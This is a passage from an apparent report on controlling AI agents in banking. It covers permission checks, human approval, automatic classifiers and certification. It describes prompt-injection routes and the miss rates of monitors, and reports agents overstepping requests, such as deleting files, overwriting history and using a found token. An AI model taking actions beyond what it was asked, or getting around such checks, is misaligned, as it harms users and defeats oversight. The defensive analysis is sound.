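Banks already have long written procedures, and a model can translate them into rules. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues convert company policies into code that runs before each tool call. They do this before deployment, so staff can review the code once and the check then applies the same rules every time.

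Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model translating a document into rules may drop a clause, add a rule that the document does not support or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the document. The document itself can also be unclear. If the bank's manual allows refunds "up to $100", the limit could apply to each fee, each customer or each day. A model will choose one, and the code will look equally precise whichever it chose.

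The method in *Policy-as-Prompt* links each rule to its source text, includes human review, and turns the rules into instructions for a model that classifies the agent's behaviour. A reviewer can trace a rule back to the regulation, but the model may apply it differently from case to case.

With either method, a staff member who approves the translated rules can answer for them much as if they had written the rules themselves. If nobody reviews the rules, the bank enforces rules that none of its staff has read.

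### Rules that a model writes for each task

A fixed policy suits an agent with one job. It works less well for a personal assistant, which needs to send money when its user asks for a refund to someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of an inbox. Tiffany and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built Sapien for such assistants. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a policy for that task alone. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", a simplified policy might be:

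```
list_transactions@tx .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(sender_in_tx),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_in_tx))
```

The dot means "then", and `@tx` stores the list of transactions. The model also wrote the two predicates, which are short functions that compare the payment with that list. The agent must look up last week's transactions before it pays, and it can pay only someone who appears in them, and only the amount that person sent.

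The model that writes the policy does not receive emails or web pages, so text planted there cannot change the rules. The one exception is when the user asks the agent to do the tasks on an online to-do list. Sapien then reads the list and writes more rules from it, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy.

The researchers tested Sapien's policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looking for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83% to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where the tasks were longer and the attacks misused tools that the task itself needed. There, Sapien's policies ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the tool list ruled out 32%.

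Sapien treats the user's request as trusted, which is reasonable when the user is the principal. At the bank, the customer types the request but the bank is the principal. If the customer writes "refund me $500", Sapien could produce a policy that allows the refund. The bank would have to apply its own limits and use the generated policy only to restrict the agent further. Sapien also took an average of 43 to 100 seconds to write the policy on AgentDojo's short tasks, which is a long wait for a customer in a chat.

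Tiffany and colleagues consider it an advantage that no person has to write or audit the policies. For a regulated institution this is also a drawback, because if a rule is mistaken, there is no reviewer who can explain it. The institution would still be responsible for the result. To reconstruct a decision, it would need to keep the request, the generated policy and a record of which model wrote the policy.

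### The cost in completed tasks

Schneider points out that stopping more runs never breaks an enforceable rule. The strictest monitor stops every run, so it satisfies every such rule but allows no work. A figure for blocked attacks therefore means little without a figure for completed tasks.

| Check | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, strict data-flow rules | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 33.2% |
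| FORGE, rules on each action's source | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, airline rules | τ²-Bench | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Sapien | AgentDojo | | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 20 tasks on four models | 45 of 80 | 43 of 80 |

The figures don't show whether FORGE or Sapien is better, because the tests used different models. FORGE's AgentDojo results come from GPT-4o, which is much older than the models in the Sapien tests and may have been worse at finding a permitted route.

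Two sets of FORGE rules can be compared on AgentDojo. The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Under the other set, permission depends on whether the user requested the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs under the strict rules, 0.9% under the others, and 14.1% without either. The strict rules therefore added very little protection over the others, while losing nearly a third of the tasks.

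More detailed rules can block fewer actions. On Toolathlon, agents completed fewer tasks with the simple tool list than with Sapien. The model that wrote the list had to allow a tool such as email completely or not at all, and it often withheld a sensitive tool that the task turned out to need. Sapien could allow the tool within narrow limits.

Sapien's own false refusals often came from guesses about data that the policy's author had not seen. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the user's name for it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another case, the user asked to change a standing order for rent, and the check blocked the change because the bank had recorded the order as a single payment.

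A false refusal matters more when the agent has no other way to do the job. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call, because Sapien had mostly blocked the one action that the task required. The bank's agent would also have no alternative if a check wrongly refused the $80 refund, since `issue_refund` is its only way to pay.

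## Approval by a person

When a check blocks an action that may be justified, or a decision needs judgement, the software can refer the case to a person. An *approval* is a person's explicit consent to one described action before it runs.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the software holds an action until a person decides whether to allow it. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. Only the first is a permission check. A supervisor watching the bank's agent can suspend it after a bad refund to prevent more, but that refund has already gone out.

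A delay narrows the difference between requiring a supervisor's approval and letting the supervisor cancel. If the bank holds every refund for an hour before paying it, the supervisor has an hour to cancel it. But if the supervisor is at lunch, the refund still goes out, whereas a required approval would leave it unpaid.

Many developers work on the loop, watching a coding agent's output and stepping in when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they work this way. The paper also cites usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Working on the loop can suit code, which a developer can usually restore, but not an email to a landlord, which can't be unsent.

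### What makes an approval real

A click on "approve" is good evidence of consent only if:

- the person sees the exact action and its effects;
- the person has the time and knowledge to judge it;
- the person can refuse without penalty;
- the action that runs is the one the person approved.

The digest described earlier takes care of the last condition. The others depend on the screen, the workload and the employer.

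Many approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 problem reports partly to prompts that displayed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. One such command, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. At the bank, a prompt that showed only "issue_refund, $80, duplicate fee" would have a similar fault, because the approver needs to see both fee entries to judge whether one duplicates the other.

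Even a small penalty for refusing, such as having to write an explanation when approving takes one click, gives an approver with a long queue a reason to approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure affects how closely people examine an agent's requests. They recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. Some tools also let the approver edit an action, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Someone at the bank could then correct an amount from $90 to $80 without sending the complaint back.

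### The Citigroup trade of May 2022

A trading error at Citigroup's London broker-dealer shows how an approval can fail even when the correct figure is on the screen. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, describes a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order for $444 billion.

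A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only 18 without scrolling down. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" without reading them all. A final box gave the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had already checked the size in another field, which showed −58,000,000, and the digits matched what the trader expected. They matched because a price feed was down, so the software had multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price.

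The same system also had hard blocks, which no trader could override, and they stopped $248 billion of the order. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million. Its New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of an order, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

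People who monitored the system instead of approving each action did no better. The desk covering for the usual monitoring team received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none of them.

The incident didn't involve an AI agent, and one incident can't show how often approvals fail. But it lets us compare the two controls on a single order, and the automatic limits stopped everything they covered.

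### How people handle repeated requests

Claude Code users originally had to approve each command or file change. They approved 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

The August article also reports an experiment that directly tested how carefully people review permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

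Anthropic ran the same commands past its automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers had approved 800 of those 937, and they blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer would be with a live database. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if it can run longer without interruption. Even so, a bank would need its own evidence before assuming that its staff do much better.

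People are also careless about requests unrelated to code. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action took about eight seconds per decision and approved these seven 40.3% of the time, yet they reported feeling in control.

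A user may welcome an extra action, so approving one isn't always a mistake. For instance, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the figure falls to 32%, but it still includes reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. An approver at the bank has less freedom than these users, because the bank's limits still apply.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without a close look. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70%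 often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. They were still more likely to do so after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

Over several months, approval may also become a habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

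### Evidence from medicine

Hospitals have dealt with both problems for longer. Clinicians can develop *alert fatigue*, paying less attention to warnings as they multiply. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. Clinicians may have too much to process, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts, meaning that they heeded the warning, fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. They were therefore letting more orders through despite the warnings.

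*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, and it doesn't require fatigue. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

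| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The researchers chose the errors and their frequency, so the percentages don't predict performance with a real product. The bank's approver is in a similar position, though, because the agent labels its proposed refund "duplicate fee" and the approver reads that conclusion before looking at the record. A prompt that showed the fee entries first might reduce the effect.

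### An automatic classifier in place of the person

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with *auto mode*, in which a guard model decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The guard model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the guard model. A quick yes-or-no filter checks each call first. If the filter flags a call, the guard model considers it again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

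Anthropic tested the full system on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower step removed most of those interruptions but let through more of the dangerous actions. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for the two steps together could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history.

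In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the experiment, the classifier scored better than people who were clicking through prompts, and their performance is a low standard for a bank to adopt.

### Two thousand actions a day

Suppose the bank's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and someone must approve each one. At 30 seconds each, that is

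2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours.

The bank would need at least two people working full shifts without a break, and more likely three. One person taking eight seconds, as Yan's participants did, could finish in under four and a half hours, so a bank short of staff could easily clear the queue by letting reviewers work at that speed.

Now suppose 600 of the actions are refunds, and 60 of those are for more than $50. The bank could send only these 60 to a person.

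| Sent to a person | Actions a day | At 30 seconds each | At 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000 | 16.7 hours | 100 hours |
| All refunds | 600 | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| Refunds above $50 | 60 | 30 minutes | 3 hours |

With three minutes per refund, the approver can open the customer's record and compare the fees. An approver who sees the same $80 fee 20 times in a morning may also spot a repeated mistake, such as the one involving the renamed fee.

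The other 540 refunds then go out without a person's approval. If 1% are wrong, at an average of $25, the bank loses about $135 a day. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take four and a half hours, which could easily cost more than the errors, even if the reviewer caught every one.

A dollar threshold for approval leaves two gaps. It misses a large refund split into smaller ones unless it applies to the customer's total for the day. It also misses emails, which have no dollar value, even though one email could do more harm than any refund. An automatic check on the recipient has to cover emails.

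### Fewer approvals, better chosen

At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said that agentic AI challenged the concept of keeping a person in the loop (Bank of England, 2026). Several also said that the traditional way of validating a model, which emphasises how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable as these systems spread. They suggested more testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of the whole system instead.

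These are the firms' views, not the Bank's, and firms have an interest in lighter procedures. The summary gives no figures. But the doubt is reasonable, given how people handle repeated prompts. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar point from members of the Consortium, a group that discusses AI in finance. In June, however, one of the group's workshops listed a human in the loop among the features that help make an AI system explainable and transparent.

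The firms' alternative doesn't cover everything an approval is for. Testing happens before the agent deals with a particular customer, and monitoring may detect a bad email only after it has been sent. A guardrail can stop the email before it is sent, but only if someone has written a rule that applies to it. The difficulty with approvals is therefore better seen as a reason to use fewer of them and keep them for cases where a person's judgement adds something. If the bank owes a customer $140, for example, the check should refuse the refund and a supervisor should decide whether to authorise an exception.

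Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself to stop people approving actions that go too far. In another of Yan's groups, a model dealt with eight of the 18 actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46.1% of those seven, no fewer than when they decided on all 18 actions. People in a third group set their own rules in advance and mostly chose "ask", which brought the average down to about 11 prompts. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in that group, nearly all because the user approved them when asked. Yan recruited some people only for this group, so the assignment was not fully random.

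The model in that study flagged the right actions, but people still approved many of them. A bank that uses a guard model to choose cases for approval could have the same problem. If an action should never happen, such as emailing a customer's records to a stranger, the check should block it outright.

People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to code were less likely to approve four types of risky action. Among developers, 65% wanted an agent to stop and check before changing critical, live or security-sensitive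 code, and 57% wanted it to do so when its instructions were ambiguous.

### Whether the approver takes the blame

An approval records who allowed an action. Suppose a bank employee has 30 seconds to review each refund, sees only the amount and the reason code, and approves a refund that the agent proposed because it misread a record. The log will show that the employee approved the refund, although the employee had no way to detect the mistake. The bank could then blame the employee for a fault in its system.

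In the Citigroup case, the regulators held the firm responsible. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, identifies the trader's input mistake as the immediate cause, but criticises warnings that traders could easily "click through". The PRA fined the firm £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, partly because of the design of these pop-up warnings. The two notices concern the firm's breaches, so they don't settle how an employer might treat the person who clicked.

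Removing all responsibility from approvers would probably make them less careful. Dratsch told the RSNA, a society of radiologists, that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. But accountability can improve a decision only if the approver has the means to make a better one. It would be fair to hold the approver responsible for ignoring a mismatch on the screen, and the bank responsible for information missing from the screen and for how much time the approver had.

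To separate the two, the bank has to record the answer, what the approver saw and how long the request was open. It can also test its approvers by occasionally inserting a wrong refund that the software will not pay even if they approve it, much as the vendor did with dangerous commands. If they approve most of these, the bank should change the prompts or the workload before it relies on their approvals. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

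## What an institution can certify before an agent acts

Approvals and refusals take effect while an agent is working. Before the bank switches its agent on, someone has to decide what the bank can truthfully promise about it. A *certification* is a promise, backed by evidence and made before a system is used, that the system will stay within stated limits.

Suppose the bank's developers run 1,000 practice conversations, and the agent never tries to refund more than $100. The result of this test describes only those conversations. The company that trained the model supplies documentation, called a system card, which describes how it built and examined the model, but the company didn't know which tools the bank would connect to it. The bank's licence permits it to take deposits and doesn't concern any particular software. A certificate goes further than all three because it commits the bank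 to a claim about refunds the agent has yet to make.

Some AI certificates cover the institution instead of the agent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under this standard, an auditor can certify that a bank has sound procedures without making any claim about how its refund agent behaves.

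Hsu, who once led the US regulator of national banks, and colleagues propose a document for each agent that makes a claim someone could prove false. For the bank's agent, the claim might be:

> In retail customer service, this agent works reliably without case-by-case approval when it reads the logged-in customer's record, writes to that customer and refunds them up to $100, and when every tool call goes through a permission check.

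The evidence for a claim can have one of three levels: the bank has only described its own settings, the bank has tested them, or an independent assessor has tested them. The whole claim gets the level of its weakest part, so an independent test of the agent's permitted actions can't make up for controls that the bank has only described. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, the claim lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. Their proposal is a working draft, and they have not yet tried it on real agents.

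### The argument for certifying the check

The bank could try to base its certificate on the model or on the permission check. The argument for choosing the check has six steps, each with an objection.

| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. To certify an agent as permitted, an institution must show in advance that its actions will stay within limits. | Institutions accept known rates of error from staff and statistical models. |
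| 2. An agent chooses its actions at run time, from text that nobody has seen yet. | An agent with a narrow job mostly gets familiar requests. |
| 3. Tests cannot put a low enough ceiling on how often it will break a limit. | Software can run huge numbers of tests cheaply. |
| 4. No inspection of a model yet guarantees its conduct. | Inspection is improving, and several kinds of evidence together may be enough. |
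| 5. So the certificate cannot rest on the model alone. | This follows only if a measured error rate isn't good enough. |
| 6. It can rest on a check whose rules are finite and open to inspection. | The rules may be wrong, or the agent may get around them. |

The bank's agent has only three tools, but customers can describe a problem in endless ways. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* that nobody can test every path such an agent might take, because a small change in wording can lead to a different series of actions.

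Most conversations are predictable when the agent's job is narrow, and tests of ordinary fee complaints will give the bank a fair idea of how the agent usually behaves. But the costly cases described earlier involved unusual conditions, such as a renamed fee or an instruction in a payment reference. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that work before deployment can make unsafe behaviour rarer, but that not every condition can be anticipated.

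### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose the bank runs *n* independent trials and the agent passes all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Doctors have used this formula for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

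Now suppose the bank uses the agent for all its customers, and it takes 200,000 actions a day.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Bad actions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | about 52,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The row for ten trials comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which examines a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. These bounds are worst cases. If every failure rate was equally likely before the trials, the chance that the agent fails on the eleventh attempt is about 8.3%, well below the bound of 25.9%. But an institution that certifies an agent has to allow for the worst case consistent with the evidence, which after 3,000 clean trials is still 200 bad actions a day.

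A test with 600,000 trials would also reject good agents. An agent with a true rate of one bad action a day would have only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it could take no more than about one bad action a month.

Software can feasibly run 600,000 trials, since a live agent would take that many actions in three days. But someone also has to judge whether the agent passed each trial, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 10,000 hours. A program could do the scoring instead, but if it can recognise a forbidden refund from the tool call and the bank's records, the bank could use the same program to refuse that refund in live use.

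Much smaller tests are enough for common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, the tester needs 2,995 trials for the same assurance, and the model would pass a test of only 520 trials 59% of the time. The bank should therefore use a few hundred realistic conversations to rule out an agent that mishandles one customer in a hundred.

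These calculations assume that the trials are independent. But testers often write many versions of one scenario, and an agent that passes one version will probably pass the others. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If the 3,000 trials came in families of 25 versions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would carry roughly as much information as 880 independent trials. The bound would rise from 200 bad actions a day to about 680.

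Trials must also resemble the agent's real work. An agent that fails only on unfamiliar fee names will pass every test that uses familiar ones. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures does not limit how often the agent may fail in use unless something links the test cases to the real ones. A clean record from supervised work has a similar weakness. If a reviewer rejected the agent's bad proposals, the record partly reflects the reviewer's judgment, which will be missing when the agent works alone.

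Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, are more optimistic about tests and propose certifying agents through simulation. Their pilot generated 1,800 scenarios for financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam, and evaluated them against 125 regulatory requirements. This averaged 360 scenarios for each of five combinations of industry and legal regime. An agent that passed 360 independent scenarios could still fail about 0.8% of the time. Simulation can reveal before release that an agent ignores a requirement. Tuan and Sanyal intend it to complement controls on the running agent.

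Even 600,000 clean trials are no longer valid evidence once the model changes, because they were run on the old model. A bank that replaced its model four times a year would need 2.4 million trials a year to keep the same bound.

The formula also doesn't cover an adversary, who looks for the inputs most likely to cause a failure and keeps trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers agents that might complete a dangerous task in several steps. It distinguishes evidence about single attempts from the risk of a campaign of many attempts, which depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. The same applies to an attacker at the bank. Suppose an attack needs two steps, each with a 1% chance of working. If any failed attempt sends the attacker back to the start, the attack takes 10,100 attempts on average. If the first success lasts, it takes 200. The non-owner who got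 a link into Ash's memory file had this advantage, because the link was still there the next day.

### Whether inspecting the model would help

An engineer can read a conventional program to find out when it pays a refund, but nobody can yet do this with a language model, because its behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training rather than from written rules. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small neural networks, for example that slightly altering an image will not change how the network labels it. They have no comparable proof that a large language model will never request a $500 refund, whatever the customer writes.

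Training and instructions don't fill this gap, because training only makes a behavior more likely and instructions work only if the model complies. Szpruch and colleagues call limits in a prompt "advisory" for this reason.

Several imperfect kinds of evidence might still add up to a strong case. Makers of cars, spacecraft and unmanned aircraft already use *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments that connect a safety claim to the evidence for it. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), proposals to extend them to agents don't yet specify what record of an agent's steps would be enough. Better inspection methods could also change what an institution can certify. For now, good test results and careful training give the bank reason to expect good conduct, but it can't use them to guarantee how the agent will handle every refund.

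### Banks already rely on fallible staff and models

The hardest objection to answer is that banks have never needed a promise that mistakes won't happen. They employ clerks who make them, and they use credit and fraud models with known error rates. Nobody certifies that a clerk will never pay the wrong customer, so it seems unreasonable to demand more of an agent.

The objection is right about mistakes within the limits. If the agent wrongly refunds one $80 fee in 500, the bank can measure that rate, compare it with its clerks' rate and decide whether it can afford the loss. An agent that made mistakes less often than the clerks would be an improvement.

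It is less persuasive about the limits themselves. A bank that lets clerks refund up to $100 doesn't have to trust them to stay within that limit, because its payments system can block larger refunds unless a supervisor logs in. Statistical models can work within fixed limits too. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a card-fraud model approves or declines payments within milliseconds, with no person involved, but only within pre-set rules. Such a model has very few possible outputs, and the bank learns of many of its mistakes from customer complaints.

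An agent without a check lacks both safeguards. It can put any address into `send_message`, and if it sends a customer's details to a stranger, the customer may never find out. Much like the clerk or the fraud model, an agent with a check can still make mistakes but can't exceed certain limits. The comparison therefore supports certifying the check.

It also suggests that the bank should make two separate claims. One is a firm limit on what the agent can do, which rests on the check. The other is a measured error rate for decisions inside the limit, which rests on tests and later experience.

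The firm limit may be too loose to be very useful. If 60,000 of the agent's 200,000 daily actions are refunds, a limit of $100 per refund guarantees only that the agent pays out no more than $6 million a day. A $200,000 cap on the day's total would give the bank's board a more useful figure, but on an unusually busy day the check would hold back refunds that the bank owes.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

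The idea of certifying a procedure instead of the person who uses it predates AI agents. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military and commercial computer security. Military policy focused mostly on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. The comparison prompted a workshop that October to work towards a model of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

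Clark and Wilson built their model on two practices from ordinary bookkeeping:

- *Well-formed transactions.* Staff can change records only through procedures that keep them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk can't simply raise a customer's balance, because each credit needs a matching debit in another account.
- *Separation of duties.* Different people carry out different parts of a transaction. If one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises payment, none of them can alone make the company pay for goods that never came.

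People certify that each procedure leaves valid records valid, and that the list of who may run which procedure separates duties properly. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. The computer enforces these certifications by identifying each user, letting only certified procedures change the protected records, and letting users run only the procedures on their list. Each procedure must also log enough for someone to reconstruct what happened.

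Clark and Wilson also covered procedures that take in unverified data, such as something a clerk types. They require someone to certify that, for every possible input, the procedure either makes a valid change or rejects the input, so nobody has to certify the clerk's judgement. A tool call from a language model is also unverified data, so the bank can leave the model uncertified if it certifies what the refund procedure will do with anything the model might send.

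### Certifying the refund tool

For `issue_refund`, the person responsible for certification would need to establish that:

- the account belongs to the logged-in customer;
- the amount is above zero, no more than $100, and equal to a fee in the bank's ledger;
- the ledger contains that fee twice, with no earlier refund for it;
- the procedure checks for an earlier refund and posts the new one in a single indivisible step;
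- every credit to a customer has a matching debit from the bank's fee income;
- the procedure refuses everything else and logs each decision.

This work is manageable because the procedure receives only a few fields, however long and persuasive the conversation was. A permission check like Uchibeke's can test the simplest conditions, and the refund function can test those that depend on the ledger.

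Inspection can also find faults that a test of ordinary conversations would probably miss. Uchibeke's sample refund rules reject any amount above the maximum but set no minimum, so they would allow a refund of −$80, which in some payment systems might take $80 from the customer. A reviewer can notice this by reading the three short rules and fix it by adding a fourth. The AWS rule shown earlier requires the amount to be above zero.

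Separation of duties also applies to the people who manage the agent. The employee who writes the refund policy shouldn't be the one who certifies it, and neither should be able to change the policy alone once it is in use.

A supervisor who authorises refunds above $100 provides much more separation of duties than a second agent running on the same model as the first would. Clark and Wilson's approach works because two employees would have to collude to commit a fraud, but the same misleading text could fool both agents.

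### Certifying one capability at a time

A large bank may build hundreds of agents, and certifying each from scratch would be slow. Szpruch and colleagues propose validating *capabilities* instead. A capability is a bounded set of actions, together with the tools those actions may use, the constraints that software must enforce and the evidence that the capability works. For example, the bank could validate the refund procedure and its rules once, as a single capability, and then use it in its website chat, on its phone line and in its branches.

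When staff build a new agent from validated capabilities, they check what has changed since the earlier approvals. The new agent may have more autonomy or authority, its failures may do more harm, it may be more exposed to outsiders, or its mistakes may be harder to reverse. Where nothing has changed, they reuse the existing evidence. A phone agent that refunds the same fees under the same limits might need only a short review, but one that can refund $1,000 would need stronger controls.

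In one of the worked examples from Szpruch and colleagues, an agent drafts a memo on whether to lend to a company. A sentence planted in an outside document claims that the credit committee has approved the memo's release. The agent still can't release the memo, because that step is available only once the bank's system has an authenticated record of the approval. A conventional calculator also recomputes a ratio that measures the company's ability to pay its debts, and gets 1.82 where the model had 2.82. These cases are illustrations, and the researchers don't report a trial of the method at a bank.

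Two capabilities that are safe alone can be unsafe together, such as reading a customer's record and emailing a merchant. Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may miss such interactions if it evaluates capabilities separately. Hsu and colleagues, who include Szpruch, accept that shared evidence can cut costs but want a separate profile for each combination a bank deploys. Twenty capabilities can form 190 pairs, so the saving depends on how many combinations the bank uses.

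Hsu and colleagues would also let a bank certify the platform on which its staff build agents. The bank would claim that no agent on the platform can exceed a stated ceiling, for instance by reaching data outside its task. One counterexample would disprove the claim and void the profile of every agent that relied on it. This makes certification less work while the claim holds, but a single fault could leave the bank with hundreds of uncertified agents on the same day.

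### What a certificate of the check leaves out

An agent can act unwisely without breaking a rule. It might refund a fee the customer owed because the ledger wrongly listed it twice, or send her a permitted email that makes her complaint worse. Hsu and colleagues state that a platform's certificate would cover only containment, not the quality of any agent's work. The bank still needs tests, samples of finished conversations and customers' complaints to judge that.

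The rules can be wrong, for instance if they misstate the bank's manual. The check would then work as certified and still let the agent exceed its authority. To catch this, somebody who knows the bank's business has to compare the rules with what the bank intended.

The agent may also be able to bypass the check. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluators examine which unauthorised effects an agent's permissions still make possible, as well as what it did in a test. At the bank, this would mean listing every key that can move money and trying to pay a refund without the check. Uchibeke cites Proof-of-Guardrail, which uses protected hardware to produce evidence that a check ran. That would help an auditor confirm that the check handled a particular refund, but it would not reveal a spare key to the payments system in an unrelated file, like the token that the PocketOS agent found.

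## What laws and supervisors require

US law already requires some firms to certify a check that runs before each action. A broker with a direct connection to a stock exchange must have automated limits that stop bad orders before they reach the market, and its chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the law. Most other rules and guidance that are relevant to agents are less demanding.

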